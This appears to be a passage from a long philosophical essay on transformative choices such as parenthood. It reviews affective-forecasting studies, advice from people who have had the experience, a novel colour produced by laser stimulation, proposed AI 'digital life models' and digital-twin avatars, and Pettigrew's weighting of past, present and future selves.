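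If Arpaly is right about this, a prospective parent could learn much of what she doesn't know by asking for details. But people often don't believe what they hear. They try to understand someone by imagining themselves in her place, which is a sensible way to start, but they can become convinced that she must feel as they would. Arpaly calls this "runaway simulation". For decades she thought that anyone who claimed to be full after eating a salad was lying to her or to himself. In a much more serious example, people with severe depression tell their partners or parents how terrible they feel. The relatives can't imagine such misery without a cause, so they decide that the depressed person is seeking attention. Arpaly also imagines an academic with a new baby who had heard that he would get no research done in the first few months. He ignored this because he could easily picture himself working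 while the baby slept.

Arpaly thinks that one of the hardest things to imagine is having a desire one lacks. A person who finds baseball dull can't easily picture the life of a fan, because what someone wants affects what she finds pleasant or unpleasant. This is a serious limitation when an experience changes what a person wants. A woman who imagines caring for a baby with her present desires may correctly picture the broken nights and cancelled plans but still misjudge how that life would feel to a mother who no longer minds missing parties.

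### How well people forecast their happiness

If transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should be worse at predicting how such experiences will affect them. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) tests this using existing research on *affective forecasting*, the prediction of one's own future feelings. In a typical study, one group of people predicts how happy they will be after an event, such as a football game or a medical diagnosis, and another group reports how happy they are afterwards. Forecasters tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long the event will affect them.

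Mathony and Messerli classified 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by whether they concerned a transformative or a familiar event. They excluded studies that asked about particular emotions rather than happiness in general, and others that did not fit their criteria. This left four studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of familiar events, with 4,104. For each study, they calculated the size of the gap between predicted and reported happiness in standard deviations, ignoring its direction. They averaged these gaps, giving larger studies more weight.

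| | Transformative events | Familiar events |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 44 |
| Participants | 926 | 4,104 |
| Average gap between predicted and reported happiness | 0.706 | 0.697 |

The two averages are almost the same, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Because that result does not show that there is no difference, Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test, which indicated that any difference was smaller than 0.24, the lowest threshold for a clinically relevant effect that they found in the psychological literature. They conclude that people forecast badly in both cases, and that the transformative nature of an experience is not what makes it hard to imagine.

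This is a difficulty for Paul. It suggests that people who have been through a kind of event before are about as bad at predicting how the next one will affect them as people who have never been through one. First-hand experience may therefore be a less reliable guide than her argument assumes.

But four studies are a small basis for Mathony and Messerli's claim that the result "falsifies Paul's main argument". Their statistical test also appears to count each participant, rather than each study, as a separate observation, since the 2,367 degrees of freedom they report are far too many for 48 studies. That would make the result look more certain than it is, because people in the same study all faced the same event and answered the same questions.

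Most of the studies also compared one group's forecasts with another group's reports. If half of all prospective parents overestimated how happy they would be, and the other half underestimated it by the same amount, the average forecast would match the average report even though every forecast was wrong. Paul's prospective parent wants to know which kind of parent she would be, and a comparison of averages can't show whether people can predict that about themselves.

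It is also unclear whether the participants used their imaginations. Mathony and Messerli think it likely that people asked how happy they will be try to picture it from the inside, but admit they can't rule out that people instead reason, for example, that most people cope fairly well with most things. In either case, the studies measured predicted happiness, and a participant could predict perfectly how happy she would be after a diagnosis without having any idea what living with the disease would be like.

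A better test would ask people to predict how a major life change would feel and then follow them through it. Such work is hard because researchers can't make people parents or converts on demand, as Crockett explains in her 2026 survey in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers have given volunteers psychedelic drugs in the laboratory and recorded changes in what the volunteers knew and cared about. They have also studied people during transformative psychedelic and spiritual experiences outside the laboratory. Crockett thinks long-term studies may be needed to capture lasting changes. The research she describes is mainly about how people change and how they make decisions about such changes, and she mentions no study that compares people's forecasts of a life change with what they later felt.

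### Asking someone who has been through it

If people are poor at forecasting their own feelings, they might do better to rely on the reaction of someone who has already had the experience. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2009. In the first, undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute "speed date" with a particular male student. According to Time, some of the women saw his photograph and a short profile that included his height, hometown and favorite film. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. The women who saw the rating predicted more accurately. The published result rests on 25 women, although Time reported 33. In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, and again one other person's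 reaction was a better guide than information about the event itself.

The participants believed the opposite, that they would predict more accurately from information about the event, much as Arpaly would expect. In the record of a later National Science Foundation grant, the investigators say they repeated the result with a Korean sample. They also say that people trusted friends' reports more than strangers', although the two were equally useful.

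These experiments measured predicted enjoyment, and a score out of 100 doesn't convey what a date is like. The women presumably already knew roughly what a date is like from having met and talked to other men, but not what this man would be like. The experiments therefore show that a stranger's report can be a better guide to enjoyment than a description when the kind of experience is familiar. Extending this to new kinds of experience requires a further argument.

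Gilbert would argue that people are much more alike than they think. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that if two randomly chosen people ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 percent. For example, everybody prefers a weekend in Paris to a blow on the head. According to the article, other people's reports are a poor guide in the rare cases where responses vary widely, such as choosing a favorite number.

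Parenthood falls somewhere between Paris and the favorite number, and where it falls matters a good deal. Suppose that parents rate their experience out of 100, that the standard deviation of their ratings is 20 points, and that a woman has no idea which parents she resembles. If she uses one random parent's rating as her forecast, her typical error will be about 28 points (20 times the square root of 2), because both that parent's rating and her own may be far from the average. If she uses the average rating of a great many parents, her typical error falls to 20 points. Asking more parents won't reduce it further, because the remaining error comes from the variation among parents.

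To do better, she has to find parents who resemble her in the ways that matter. Paul objects, in a passage that Mathony and Messerli quote, that a woman doesn't know which psychological similarities between her and her friends are relevant to how happy a child would make her, and that no well-documented research would tell her. Researchers might have filled that gap since then, or might still fill it.

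### What a statistic tells one person

Sarah Moss (2018) defends Paul on different grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Moss thinks people can know probabilities. Suppose half of the women who give birth say the experience was miraculous. It seems that a pregnant woman could know there is a 50 percent chance it will be miraculous for her, even though she can't know that it will be.

Now suppose that among women who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body, only 10 percent say this. A woman who is going to decline one does not know that her chance is 50 percent, because that figure is wrong for her group. Moss adds that a woman who can't rule out being in that group doesn't know her chance is 50 percent either. A person considering parenthood may have no idea which of her traits would put her in an exceptional group, so she could have excellent statistics about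 parents and still not know her own chances.

She may not need this knowledge to choose. If half of all women decline the epidural, 90 percent of those who accept it must find the birth miraculous, since the average of 10 and 90 is 50. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline should calculate her own chance as (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5. On Moss's view she doesn't know that her chance is 50 percent, but that is still the most reasonable figure for her to use, and the expected-value calculation requires only reasonable degrees of confidence. Moss's argument therefore supports Paul's claim about what a prospective parent can know more than it supports Paul's claim about what that parent can rationally do.

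It is also unclear how thoroughly a person must rule out being exceptional. Any patient might have an undiscovered trait that makes a drug work differently for her. If that possibility were enough to deprive her of knowledge, hardly anyone would know anything from medical statistics. The argument is stronger when there is reason to expect hidden groups of people who respond differently, and the sharp disagreement among parents may be such a reason.

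### A color nobody had seen

Most examples in this debate are either imaginary or too familiar to count as clearly new. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) describe a real experience that seems to have been new to everyone. They showed people a color outside the range of normal human vision, which they named "olo".

The human eye detects color with three types of cone cell, which respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths. Any ordinary light that stimulates the medium-wavelength cones also stimulates at least one other type. The researchers mapped between one and two thousand cones in each participant's retina by type. They then tracked the eye's movements and aimed tiny pulses of laser light at the medium-wavelength cones alone. They estimated that only about a third of the light the cones captured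 went to the intended cells, but this was enough to produce a color that no ordinary light can.

Three of the five participants were coauthors of the paper. The other two worked in one of the laboratories but did not know the purpose of the study. Each participant looked at a fixed point and saw the color in a small square off to one side. They made 222 color matches in all, using olo and other colors that the system produced. They could match olo to the purest blue-green light available only by adding white light to olo, which shows that olo was more saturated. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses at the wrong cells, the effect disappeared and the participants saw the laser's ordinary color.

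The participants called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the purest ordinary light of a similar hue. Their descriptions relied on words for familiar colors. A reader who knows teal can therefore tell roughly where olo belongs among the colors and that it is more intense than any teal she has seen, but she may still not know what it looks like.

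Kind might suggest that the reader start from the most vivid teal she can remember and imagine it becoming steadily more vivid. Nobody knows whether this would work, because the researchers did not ask the participants to imagine olo before they saw it. Unlike the forecasting studies, the experiment measured how an experience appeared to the people who had it, not how happy they were, but it did so only afterwards. There is also no sign that the color changed what the participants cared about, so for Paul's purposes olo is like durian.

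### Lives further from any yet lived

Olo was a small step beyond familiar experience, since color words could still describe how it differed from known colors. Fong and colleagues suggest a much larger step. They could try to give people with normal vision a fourth dimension of color by sending the brain the signals it would receive if some of the cones contained a new pigment. If this worked, it is not obvious that phrases like "green, a little blue" would help to describe the result.

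Scaffolding needs a starting point, and in cases like this there may be none. Kind is inclined to think that Mary can't imagine red from her black-and-white room, and that nobody can imagine having an electric or magnetic sense. But she explores a way Mary might succeed. Someone with enough musical training can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes, and if color experiences have hidden parts as chords do, Mary might be able to assemble red from parts she knows. Kind doesn't claim to have shown that Mary could do this. She thinks such cases matter little, because everyday decisions seldom involve anything so strange. Villiger notes that other defenders of imagination also grant that it may be impossible to simulate becoming a vampire beforehand.

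The deaf man considering a cochlear implant has no similar experience to draw on, but he can talk to people who have had the operation. The woman with the vampire friends can ask them, but their preferences have changed, which makes their answers hard to use. The first participant to see olo had nobody to ask. This did not matter, because the experience was a colored square that the participant could stop looking at. The first person to enter a wholly new way of life would also have nobody to ask, and would have far more to lose.

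That person would have no statistics about people who had made the same choice, so the question of whether she was an exception to them would not arise. She could not ask anyone for the small details that Arpaly thinks people overlook, since nobody would yet have come across them. To forecast in the way Zimmerman and Ullman describe, she would have to rely on a very broad category, such as "large changes in a person's life", which includes both the best and the worst things that happen to people. She would therefore have little evidence for any of the figures in her calculation.

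But few lives would be new in every respect. Someone with an additional sense might still have friends, get bored and feel pain, and she could judge those parts of her future in the usual ways. How much this would help her depends on how much of the new life's value came from the parts unlike anything she had experienced, and she might not be able to estimate that in advance.

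## Whether AI simulations of a future self can show what a life would be like

A prospective parent can find out how parents in general get on, but she can't easily tell which of them she resembles. Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* that AI might help. They propose a *digital life model*, a personalized simulation of how one person's life might unfold under each of her options. Nobody has built one, and the paper does not offer a technical blueprint.

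Such a system might forecast that a woman would probably be glad she had a child, or give her a vivid description of her life as a parent. But Paul thinks she would need to experience being a parent to know what it is like. Register and colleagues want their model to provide forecasts and descriptions, and they accept that these would not give users the experience itself.

### How a digital life model would work

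A language model trained on a woman's data would imitate her beliefs, values and personality. A second model would represent her circumstances, such as her relationship and the services near her home, along with general findings about how people's values change after certain experiences. The system would run the two models together, perhaps hundreds of times. In each run, simulated events would change the simulated woman, and her responses would affect what happened next.

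The system would then sort these simulated lives into a few groups and estimate how likely each group is. For each group, the woman would also read a story written as if by her future self, describing how that life feels and how she judges it by the values she holds by then. The story could compare the new life with things she has already experienced, much as Kind suggests people do for themselves when they imagine something unfamiliar.

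A woman calculating the expected value of parenthood needs evidence for her probabilities. She would have it if, in 1,000 reliable simulations, parenthood turned out to be worth +40 to her in 600, 0 in 300 and −80 in 100. Unlike an average for all parents, this evidence would be specific to her.

Register and colleagues give several reasons why simulations of a future self might be unreliable. Human values are complicated, and it may be too hard to predict how a new experience will change them. Small differences early in a life can have large effects later, and some important causes, such as a hidden condition that leads to schizophrenia in adulthood, may not show up in anyone's data. A forecast can also affect what it predicts, because a woman who reads about her future may decide to conform to it or rebel against it. Relationships are especially hard to forecast because the outcome depends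 on two people.

Register and colleagues' ethical worries are mostly about how people would use such a system and who would control it. Users might trust it before anyone had checked its forecasts, and fluent writing could make a bad forecast more convincing. Users might also treat a forecast as inevitable and stop deliberating. Models trained mainly on conventional lives could favor conventional choices, and a company could steer users toward choices that served its own interests. The system would need a huge amount of private information and a lot of energy. Register and colleagues think large companies would be the most likely to build it, and that this would carry the most serious risks. The researchers would start with decisions about careers and education, where the data are better and the risks easier to manage.

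### How well AI copies predict people's answers

Researchers have measured how well language models can imitate particular people. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues made AI copies of 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. A later summary under the study's original title, *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people*, measures the copies against how consistently the people themselves answered the same survey questions two weeks apart. Copies made from interviews scored 83 percent of that benchmark, those made from both interviews and surveys scored 86 percent, and those with only demographic information scored 74 percent.

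Each of these percentages is a copy's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers after two weeks. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a copy that scores 83 percent matches about 66 percent of their answers (0.83 × 0.8). Register and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 85 percent from this research as if it were the copies' accuracy, which makes the copies seem more accurate than they were.

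Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made AI copies of people who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves, then tested both the people and their copies in 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. A copy scored 1 for matching its person's answer exactly, and 0.833 for being one point off on a scale from 1 to 7. They also calculated how closely differences between the copies tracked differences between the people, using a correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

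| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The copies' accuracy was 0.748, only modestly above the 0.629 that random answers scored. Adding hundreds of extra answers did not make the copies significantly more accurate than those built from demographic facts alone. It did improve the correlation, which matters more to a woman who wants to know how she would differ from the average parent, but the correlation was still weak.

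In the earlier example, where parents rate their experience out of 100, a woman who used the average rating as her forecast was typically wrong by 20 points. If a personalized forecast had a correlation of 0.197 with parents' ratings, the typical error would fall only to about 19.6 points (20 × √(1 − 0.197²)). Halving the error would take a correlation of about 0.87. Peng and colleagues did not forecast anyone's happiness as a parent, so the correlation for such forecasts could be higher or lower.

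An AI copy of a person can also imitate her present attitudes well without showing how she would feel after a major change. If a system correctly predicts what a childless woman says about politics, or even about children, that may be useful evidence about how she would respond to parenthood, but parenthood might change those attitudes. To find out how useful the evidence is, researchers would have to record forecasts before people became parents and compare them with what the parents said later. They would also need to check whether forecasts that used personal data were more accurate than a simple average. Even then, they could check each person's forecast only for the option she chose.

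The results are harder to interpret because the person changes, as research on medical decisions illustrates. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that would predict what patients want when they can no longer decide for themselves. They report that an early prototype predicted treatment preferences with up to 70.6 percent accuracy, at least as high as typical estimates of accuracy for the people who decide on patients' behalf. But if a patient recovers and disagrees with the prediction, it may still have been right about what she wanted before, because the illness may have transformed her. Similarly, a new mother's verdict can confirm a forecast of how she would feel as a mother, but it can't show what she had reason to want beforehand.

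### Whether a personalized forecast is really about her

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI could not make transformative choices rational even if it drew correct conclusions from all the relevant data available. He points out that personal data predict nothing on their own. For example, knowing that a woman watches a lot of baby videos helps to forecast her response to parenthood only if watching them correlates with how much people value parenthood, which the system would have to learn from other people. Her data would therefore put her in a narrower group of parents, but the forecast would still reflect how that group had responded.

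The system could instead look for patterns in her own past. It might find that she usually enjoys what she has written about enthusiastically, and predict that she will enjoy parenthood because she writes enthusiastically about that too. But this pattern comes from experiences she has already had, and Villiger doubts that she can learn anything from it about an experience whose value she can't yet know.

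Most forecasts about individuals rely on what has happened to other people. A doctor who tells a patient that a drug will probably help her is relying on how it affected others, and the patient can reasonably take the drug. Mary could likewise rationally enter the Mystery Closet because of what other visitors had said. If basing a woman's forecast on a narrower group she belonged to made it more accurate, it would improve her calculation, even though the data came from other people. Villiger's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that a personalized forecast would make her choice authentic in Paul's sense, since she still couldn't imagine the life it was about.

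Villiger also raises a problem about comparing people's values. Knowing that a parent gave the experience a value of 40 is useless to a woman unless she knows how that parent's scale relates to her own. Someone can work out how Celsius relates to Fahrenheit from two shared points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, but Villiger sees no equivalent for people's values. A system could use ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" instead, though people may mean different things by them. A rough forecast based on such ratings could still help when one option looks much better than the other, but it would be less useful in a close decision.

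### Conversations with an older self

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested a simpler system that offered descriptions rather than forecasts. They recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who were each unsure which of two options to choose. Most of the decisions were about education, work or where to live, and only six were mainly about relationships or family.

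Participants answered questions about their lives and about the career, family, finances and way of life they wanted in thirty years. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 used their answers to write memories for an older self who had taken a particular option. Other software aged a photograph of the participant by thirty years, animated it and copied the participant's voice. The participant then talked with this avatar, which answered questions using the invented memories. Each participant in the avatar groups talked for at least seven minutes.

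The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group of 37 had no avatar and thought about the decision in their usual way. Three groups met an avatar who had taken option A, an avatar who had taken option B, or both. The fifth group met both and a third avatar, who had taken an option C suggested by the AI. For example, if someone who loved teaching was choosing between medicine and engineering, the system might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering.

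| Avatars | People | Change after the conversation | Same change without avatars | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | 18.4% moved to A | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | 39 | 15.4% moved to B | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | 38 | 34.2% moved to A or B | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 20.0% chose C | 2.7% | 0.019 |

According to the abstract, single avatars "significantly" increased shifts toward the option presented, but neither result reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence may be even weaker, because the figures for option A amount to 7 people out of 38 and 3 out of 37. Even the more lenient, one-sided version of the test the researchers used, Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.17. The results for two and three avatars are stronger. Their reported p-values match one-sided tests, but the stricter two-sided version still gives about 0.03 for each.

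The uptake of option C shows that people may choose something they hadn't thought of, but it doesn't show that the avatar led them to choose it. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the researchers only asked the group without avatars whether they would take a path they hadn't previously considered. A written suggestion might have worked just as well. Decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that the new option might appeal to people's deeper desires or lead them down a bad path, and that the study can't show whether AI adds anything. He would have liked the comparison group to talk to another person instead of thinking alone.

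Avatars can persuade people without being accurate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every simulated future to be good, partly because imagining bad futures can cause distress. A participant who met two avatars therefore met a contented doctor and a contented engineer, whichever career would have suited her better. The design guaranteed the avatars' enthusiasm, while the vampires' enthusiasm was hard to interpret because the bite might have caused it. The avatars' memories also drew on what participants already hoped for, so they were a poor guide to how a choice might change those hopes. The researchers stress that the avatars are not prophecies, and they measured only what participants intended to do, not how their decisions turned out.

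Participants also rated how much they valued different kinds of vividness. Accounts of achievements and overall success got the highest average rating, 5.85, though this was not significantly different from the 5.70 for accounts of meaning and purpose. The avatar's realistic appearance got 5.33. Emotional vividness, which covered relationships and how daily life felt, got the lowest rating, 5.01, although it is the closest of the four to what Paul thinks people need. Perhaps, as Reuter and Messerli's findings might suggest, participants cared less about how their lives would feel than about what they would achieve, or perhaps the avatars conveyed feelings badly.

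A good description could still correct some of the mistakes Arpaly attributes to imagination. It might include practical details that a prospective parent would never have thought of, and show how they fit together in an ordinary day. But she would need a way to tell true details from plausible inventions, and a lifelike face speaking in her own voice wouldn't help her do that.

### The difference between a description and the experience

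Villiger considers a more advanced system, in which a woman talks to a copy of herself that has undergone a simulated version of parenthood. Even if the copy predicted her new values correctly, he argues, she would be talking to something that only mimicked having been a parent. He sees no reason to think this would help her understand her future self better than talking to a real parent who used to be like her. A copy might have practical advantages, since she may not know any such parent and a model could combine the accounts of thousands, but like a real parent, it would only be describing the experience to her.

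Lewis allowed that an artificially produced experience might teach someone what descriptions can't. A virtual reality headset could let a woman hear a baby crying at four in the morning. She may already know what that is like, and the headset would not give her the attachment to her own child that Paul considers central. Register and colleagues mention proposals to use virtual reality to prepare patients for psychedelic treatment, but the aim is to help patients imagine the experience, not to induce it.

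A future device might let a woman who is deciding whether to have a child feel a parent's attachment. If it worked well enough to teach her what parental love is like, it might also change what she cared about. She would then be deciding with preferences she had partly acquired from the device, and she would still not know what years of being a parent were like.

### Forecasting lives that nobody has lived

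Register and colleagues focus on choices such as parenthood, emigration and new careers because many people have made them, so suitable data are more likely to exist. They compare their forecasts to a 70 percent chance of rain, which people can check only by counting how often it rains after many such forecasts. The first person to become a vampire would have no data about earlier vampires and no record of successful forecasts about becoming one.

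A language model could still write her a convincing account of life as a vampire, because novelists have written so many. It might read as well as an account of life as a doctor, and a system could attach a probability to it just as easily. She could not tell from the writing or the probability that only the account of life as a doctor drew on real lives.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Fong and colleagues used knowledge of how cone cells respond to light to work out how to produce a color that nobody had seen or described. But nobody has a comparably precise theory of how a new way of life would change what a person values. Even a forecast about familiar parts of that life, such as friendship, would be reliable only if those parts still mattered to the person in roughly the way they matter to people now.

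A technology that changed everyone's life would make it harder to know in advance what the new life would be like. Bioethics Today's *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* argues that if a new technology could change how humans as a species relate to what they value, its widespread adoption would raise the problem of transformative experience for all of them together. If nearly everyone adopted it at once, instead of a few people trying it first, there would be no early users to compare with everyone else, and the first data about the new way of life would arrive after the decision, from people whose values the technology might already have changed.

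## Whose preferences count when the experience changes them

Suppose a woman has a perfect forecast of her future and somehow also knows how each life would feel, with or without a child. She now assigns a value of 20 to becoming a parent and 60 to remaining childless. According to the forecast, she will value being a parent at 90 if she has a child, and will still value childlessness at 60 if she doesn't. Even with nothing left to find out, she has to decide whether to value parenthood at 20, as she does now, or at 90, as she would after having a child.

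Bykvist suggested that a prospective parent estimate how much her future self would like being a parent. That deals with her ignorance, but it assumes that her future self's liking should count. Her present self might reply that she is making the decision, and she doesn't want a child.

### Big decisions and the young Russian

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "big decisions" are choices of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought people can't undo them. Since a person's beliefs and desires make her who she is, changing them enough turns her into what Ullmann-Margalit called a "different person".

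Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian shows how strongly someone can side with his present self. The young man, a socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, fears that he will have lost his ideals by then. He tells his wife that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells the story with a count named Pyotr, who signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants who farm them. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, after becoming conservative, he asks her to cancel it.

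Parfit thinks that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one Anna made her promise to, so he can no more release her than a stranger could. For Parfit, what matters is how closely two stages of a life are connected by shared memories, beliefs and values. The younger and older Pyotr may strictly be the same man, but the connection between them has become weak.

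Pyotr knew what he might become, so better information would not have changed his mind. But we may sympathize with him partly because we approve of his gift. If a selfish young count had made his wife promise to ignore any generous impulses he developed later, far fewer people would think she should hold the older man to it. Judgments about identity seem to work similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Molouki and colleagues in which people regarded a change as more drastic if it was negative or unwanted. When Pyotr says that he would cease to exist, he may partly be expressing how much he dislikes the man he would become.

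If the later self were somebody else, a self-interested person would have no reason to care about her happiness. The philosopher Chan makes this point about Pascal's wager, the argument that it is worth trying to believe in God for a chance of infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, the unbeliever would not be the one who enjoyed that happiness. Likewise, the parent's 90 would give the childless woman no reason to have a child. Few parents would describe their lives this way, since a new mother remembers her old life and has kept most of her friends. Chan thinks the earlier and later selves are metaphysically the same person but differ in their practical identity, which includes their central preferences and goals.

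### A weighted average of selves

In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, but he probably won't at ninety. It would be strange for him to buy it just because he likes roller coasters today, so present preferences can't be all that matters. Pettigrew also rejects the opposite policy of choosing whatever one's later self will value most, because it gives too little weight to what one values now. And he finds it implausible that there is one correct set of values that would settle every disagreement between selves.

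Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides for the group, using its own judgments about how likely each outcome is. To value an outcome, it takes a weighted average of how much each of her selves in that outcome would value it.

Ignoring past selves for now, let *w* be the weight on the woman's later self and 1 − *w* the weight on her present self. The two options then score as follows:

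- Parenthood: (1 − *w*) × 20 + *w* × 90 = 20 + 70*w*
- Childlessness: (1 − *w*) × 60 + *w* × 60 = 60

Parenthood scores higher only if 20 + 70*w* is more than 60, so *w* must be more than 4/7, or about 0.57. If she gives both selves equal weight, parenthood scores 55 and she should remain childless, even though the parent would be much happier with her life than the childless woman would be with hers. If she gives her later self a weight of 0.6, parenthood scores 62 and she should have the child.

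She can use the same method without a perfect forecast, though the calculation is longer. Suppose she has a 0.8 probability of coming to value parenthood at 90 and a 0.2 probability of valuing it at only 10. Her later self's average valuation is then 74. If the weight *w* on that self's valuation is the same in both cases, it must be more than 40/54, or about 0.74, for the method to favor parenthood. Deciding what *w* should be is harder than accounting for this uncertainty.

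### What could fix the weight

One principled answer is to give every self equal weight. If the woman is 30, expects to live to 80 and counts one self for each year from now on, 50 of her 51 selves are later ones, and together they get about 0.98 of the weight. Parenthood then comes out well ahead, and her present reluctance hardly matters.

Pettigrew thinks that equal weights would make it too easy for people to abandon their values. Consider someone who values life in her oppressive society at 2. As an activist, she could achieve modest reforms, which she would value at 4 both now and later. Or she could change nothing and train herself to approve of the oppression, and she would then value life there at 9. If she gives equal weight to one past, one present and one future self, activism scores 4 and learning to approve scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3. She should therefore learn to approve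 of the oppression instead of reducing it, a result Pettigrew calls intolerable. She could exclude selves with immoral values, but that wouldn't help with milder cases, such as someone who gives up her ambitions because easier ones would be more satisfying.

Pettigrew therefore suggests that people may reasonably give more weight to selves who share more of their present memories and beliefs, and whose values are closer to their present ones on the matters the decision affects. Fernando, for example, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he would rather leave the money to his children. If the weight on his older self stayed the same, that self's wish to keep the money could be strong enough to outweigh what Fernando wants now. On Pettigrew's proposal, the older self gets less weight as his values move further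 from Fernando's, so he doesn't gain more influence over the decision by having more extreme values.

This seems right for Fernando but has an odd consequence for the prospective parent. Suppose she expects her later self to value parenthood at 90 and gives that self a weight of 0.6. Parenthood then scores 20 + (70 × 0.6) = 62. If a corrected forecast raises the 90 to 190, her later values are much further from her present 20, so she lowers the weight to 0.2. Parenthood now scores 20 + (170 × 0.2) = 54, and she decides against having a child because the forecast of how much she would value it went up. Pettigrew does not say how quickly the weight should fall, so he could reject these figures. But any rule that gives a later self less weight the more her values differ will give her the least weight in the most transformative choices.

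Many philosophers think that preferences a person has given up should not count. Pettigrew disagrees in cases where the person's past self made sacrifices that benefit her now. He compares this to the case of Roshni, who is deciding whether to go to university. Her late grandmother gave up her own interests to teach her, and hoped she would go. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take that hope into account, and Pettigrew thinks that people can owe something similar to their past selves.

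Suppose that in her twenties the prospective parent was saving for a family and valued parenthood at 80 and childlessness at 30. If she weights that past self at 0.2, her present self at 0.3 and her later self at 0.5, parenthood scores 16 + 6 + 45 = 67 and childlessness scores 6 + 18 + 30 = 54. Without the past self, and with equal weights on the other two, childlessness scores higher, 60 to 55.

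Pettigrew accepts that rationality places few limits on the weights. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he writes that something like a moral duty requires a person to give some weight to her future selves, because her decision affects them, and to past selves to whom she owes a debt. But he says this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". Two women with the same forecast could reasonably choose differently because one gives her later self a weight of 0.5 and the other 0.6. Each can use the method to work out what follows from her weight and how high it would have to be for her to change her mind, but not to decide which weight to use.

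The weights may also change as a person ages, because each new present self can favor her own values. Fernando might pay to lock in his donation and later pay again to unlock it, leaving him worse off than if he had done neither. Some theorists see vulnerability to this kind of loss as a sign of irrationality. Pettigrew disagrees, partly because the only principled way to keep the weights fixed would be to make them equal, and people could then feel that their decisions were not their own.

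### Putting two selves on one scale

The 4/7 figure assumes that the parent's 90 is on the same scale as the childless woman's 20 and 60. Villiger's problem of comparing different people's values also arises between two stages of one life, because a woman's choices would fit equally well on a scale with a different zero point or larger units. If the parent's 90 equals only 70 on the younger woman's scale, the weight on the later self must exceed 40/50, or 0.8, for parenthood to score higher. If it equals 55, parenthood scores below childlessness at any weight.

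Pettigrew considers several ways of matching the scales. One is to set everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. But then a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would raise the value he placed on an ice cream, because it would be further from the worst thing he could think of. Another is to have the woman imagine being each of her selves and say which position she would prefer, but this requires the kind of imagination that Paul thinks people lack.

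Something that the change leaves alone, such as how much the woman likes chocolate ice cream, isn't enough to put her old and new preferences on a common scale. A complete description of an outcome includes whether she has a child, so she will value every complete outcome differently once her feelings about parenthood have changed. At most, the ice cream adds the same amount to each life as it did before, which would show that the units of the two scales are the same size but not where their zero points are.

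Pettigrew's own proposal relies on comparing differences. A parent might say that her valuation of parenthood has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between a happy marriage and a divorce. If she used to value parenthood at 20 and that gap was 70, she now values parenthood at 90 on her old scale. Two judgments like this, about different outcomes, are enough to fully match her old and new scales. Making them is easier than measuring the strength of a desire by introspection. But she can make them from experience only after the change, when she has to rely on memory for how much she used to care. Before the change, she would have to guess.

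According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul (2022) doubts that people can make meaningful comparisons of this kind, and some research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. Rough comparisons may be enough when one option is much better than the other. The task would be much harder for a single advisor who had to compare many possible lives rather than two.

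The method also requires the woman to describe her options in enough detail. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. When he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he distinguishes between an introverted and an extroverted Sophie, and allows for how his values might change as he got to know her, adopting scores 0. He concludes that the description has to include everything that any of his selves, past, present or possible, would care about. A prospective parent could perhaps manage this, but someone deciding whether to become a vampire could not if vampires care about things humans have no words for.

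### Whether a future self is someone else

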